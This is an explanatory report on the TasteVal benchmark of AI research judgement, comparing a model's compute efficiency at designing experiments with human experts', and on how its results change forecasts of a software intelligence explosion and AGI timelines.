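Writing code faster helps only until the choice of experiments becomes the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results, using eight problems that included how to select training data and how to fine-tune a model. The person or AI under test could only describe experiments, and a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so coding skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt became the standard to beat.

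Claude Opus 5.5 used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

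The models' final scores after the full 40 hours improved at a steady pace throughout the period, even as the models got much faster at matching the experts' results. Relative to the experts' scores, these final scores doubled about every 15 months.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, and none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the test can't show whether people are more inventive. Most submissions from both groups adjusted or combined existing methods, and an 8-task test on a single chip may leave little room for anything else.

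The test also leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of research judgement. Its tasks had a clear score and quick feedback, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. In the attempts they reviewed, the best human experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation, because they measured that variation first.

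Research judgement could still change the forecasts a great deal, since Tadepalli's model doesn't separately account for AI whose judgement is better than the best people's. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how fast AI's research judgement is improving and replaced Kokotajlo's guess in the AI Futures Model with that rate. The share of simulations in which better judgement alone keeps accelerating progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the kinds of judgement they didn't test will improve just as fast.

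They also added their result to the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, with no spending on human researchers, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once the weight for experiments exceeded about 30 percent. Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute is two-thirds, so on these figures the explosion would not happen until AI had replaced nearly all the human researchers.

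### How much sooner AGI might arrive

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

An explosion takes more years off long forecasts, but it doesn't necessarily make them short. If a forecaster thinks AGI would normally arrive three years after AI research is automated, three years of progress in one brings it forward by two years. If the forecaster expects it to take 30 years, ten years of progress in one brings it forward by nine, but that still leaves 20 years to go unless the acceleration continues.

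AI may also speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If the broad ones depend on data that AI companies still have to collect, AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster while an AGI able to do most people's jobs remained many years away.
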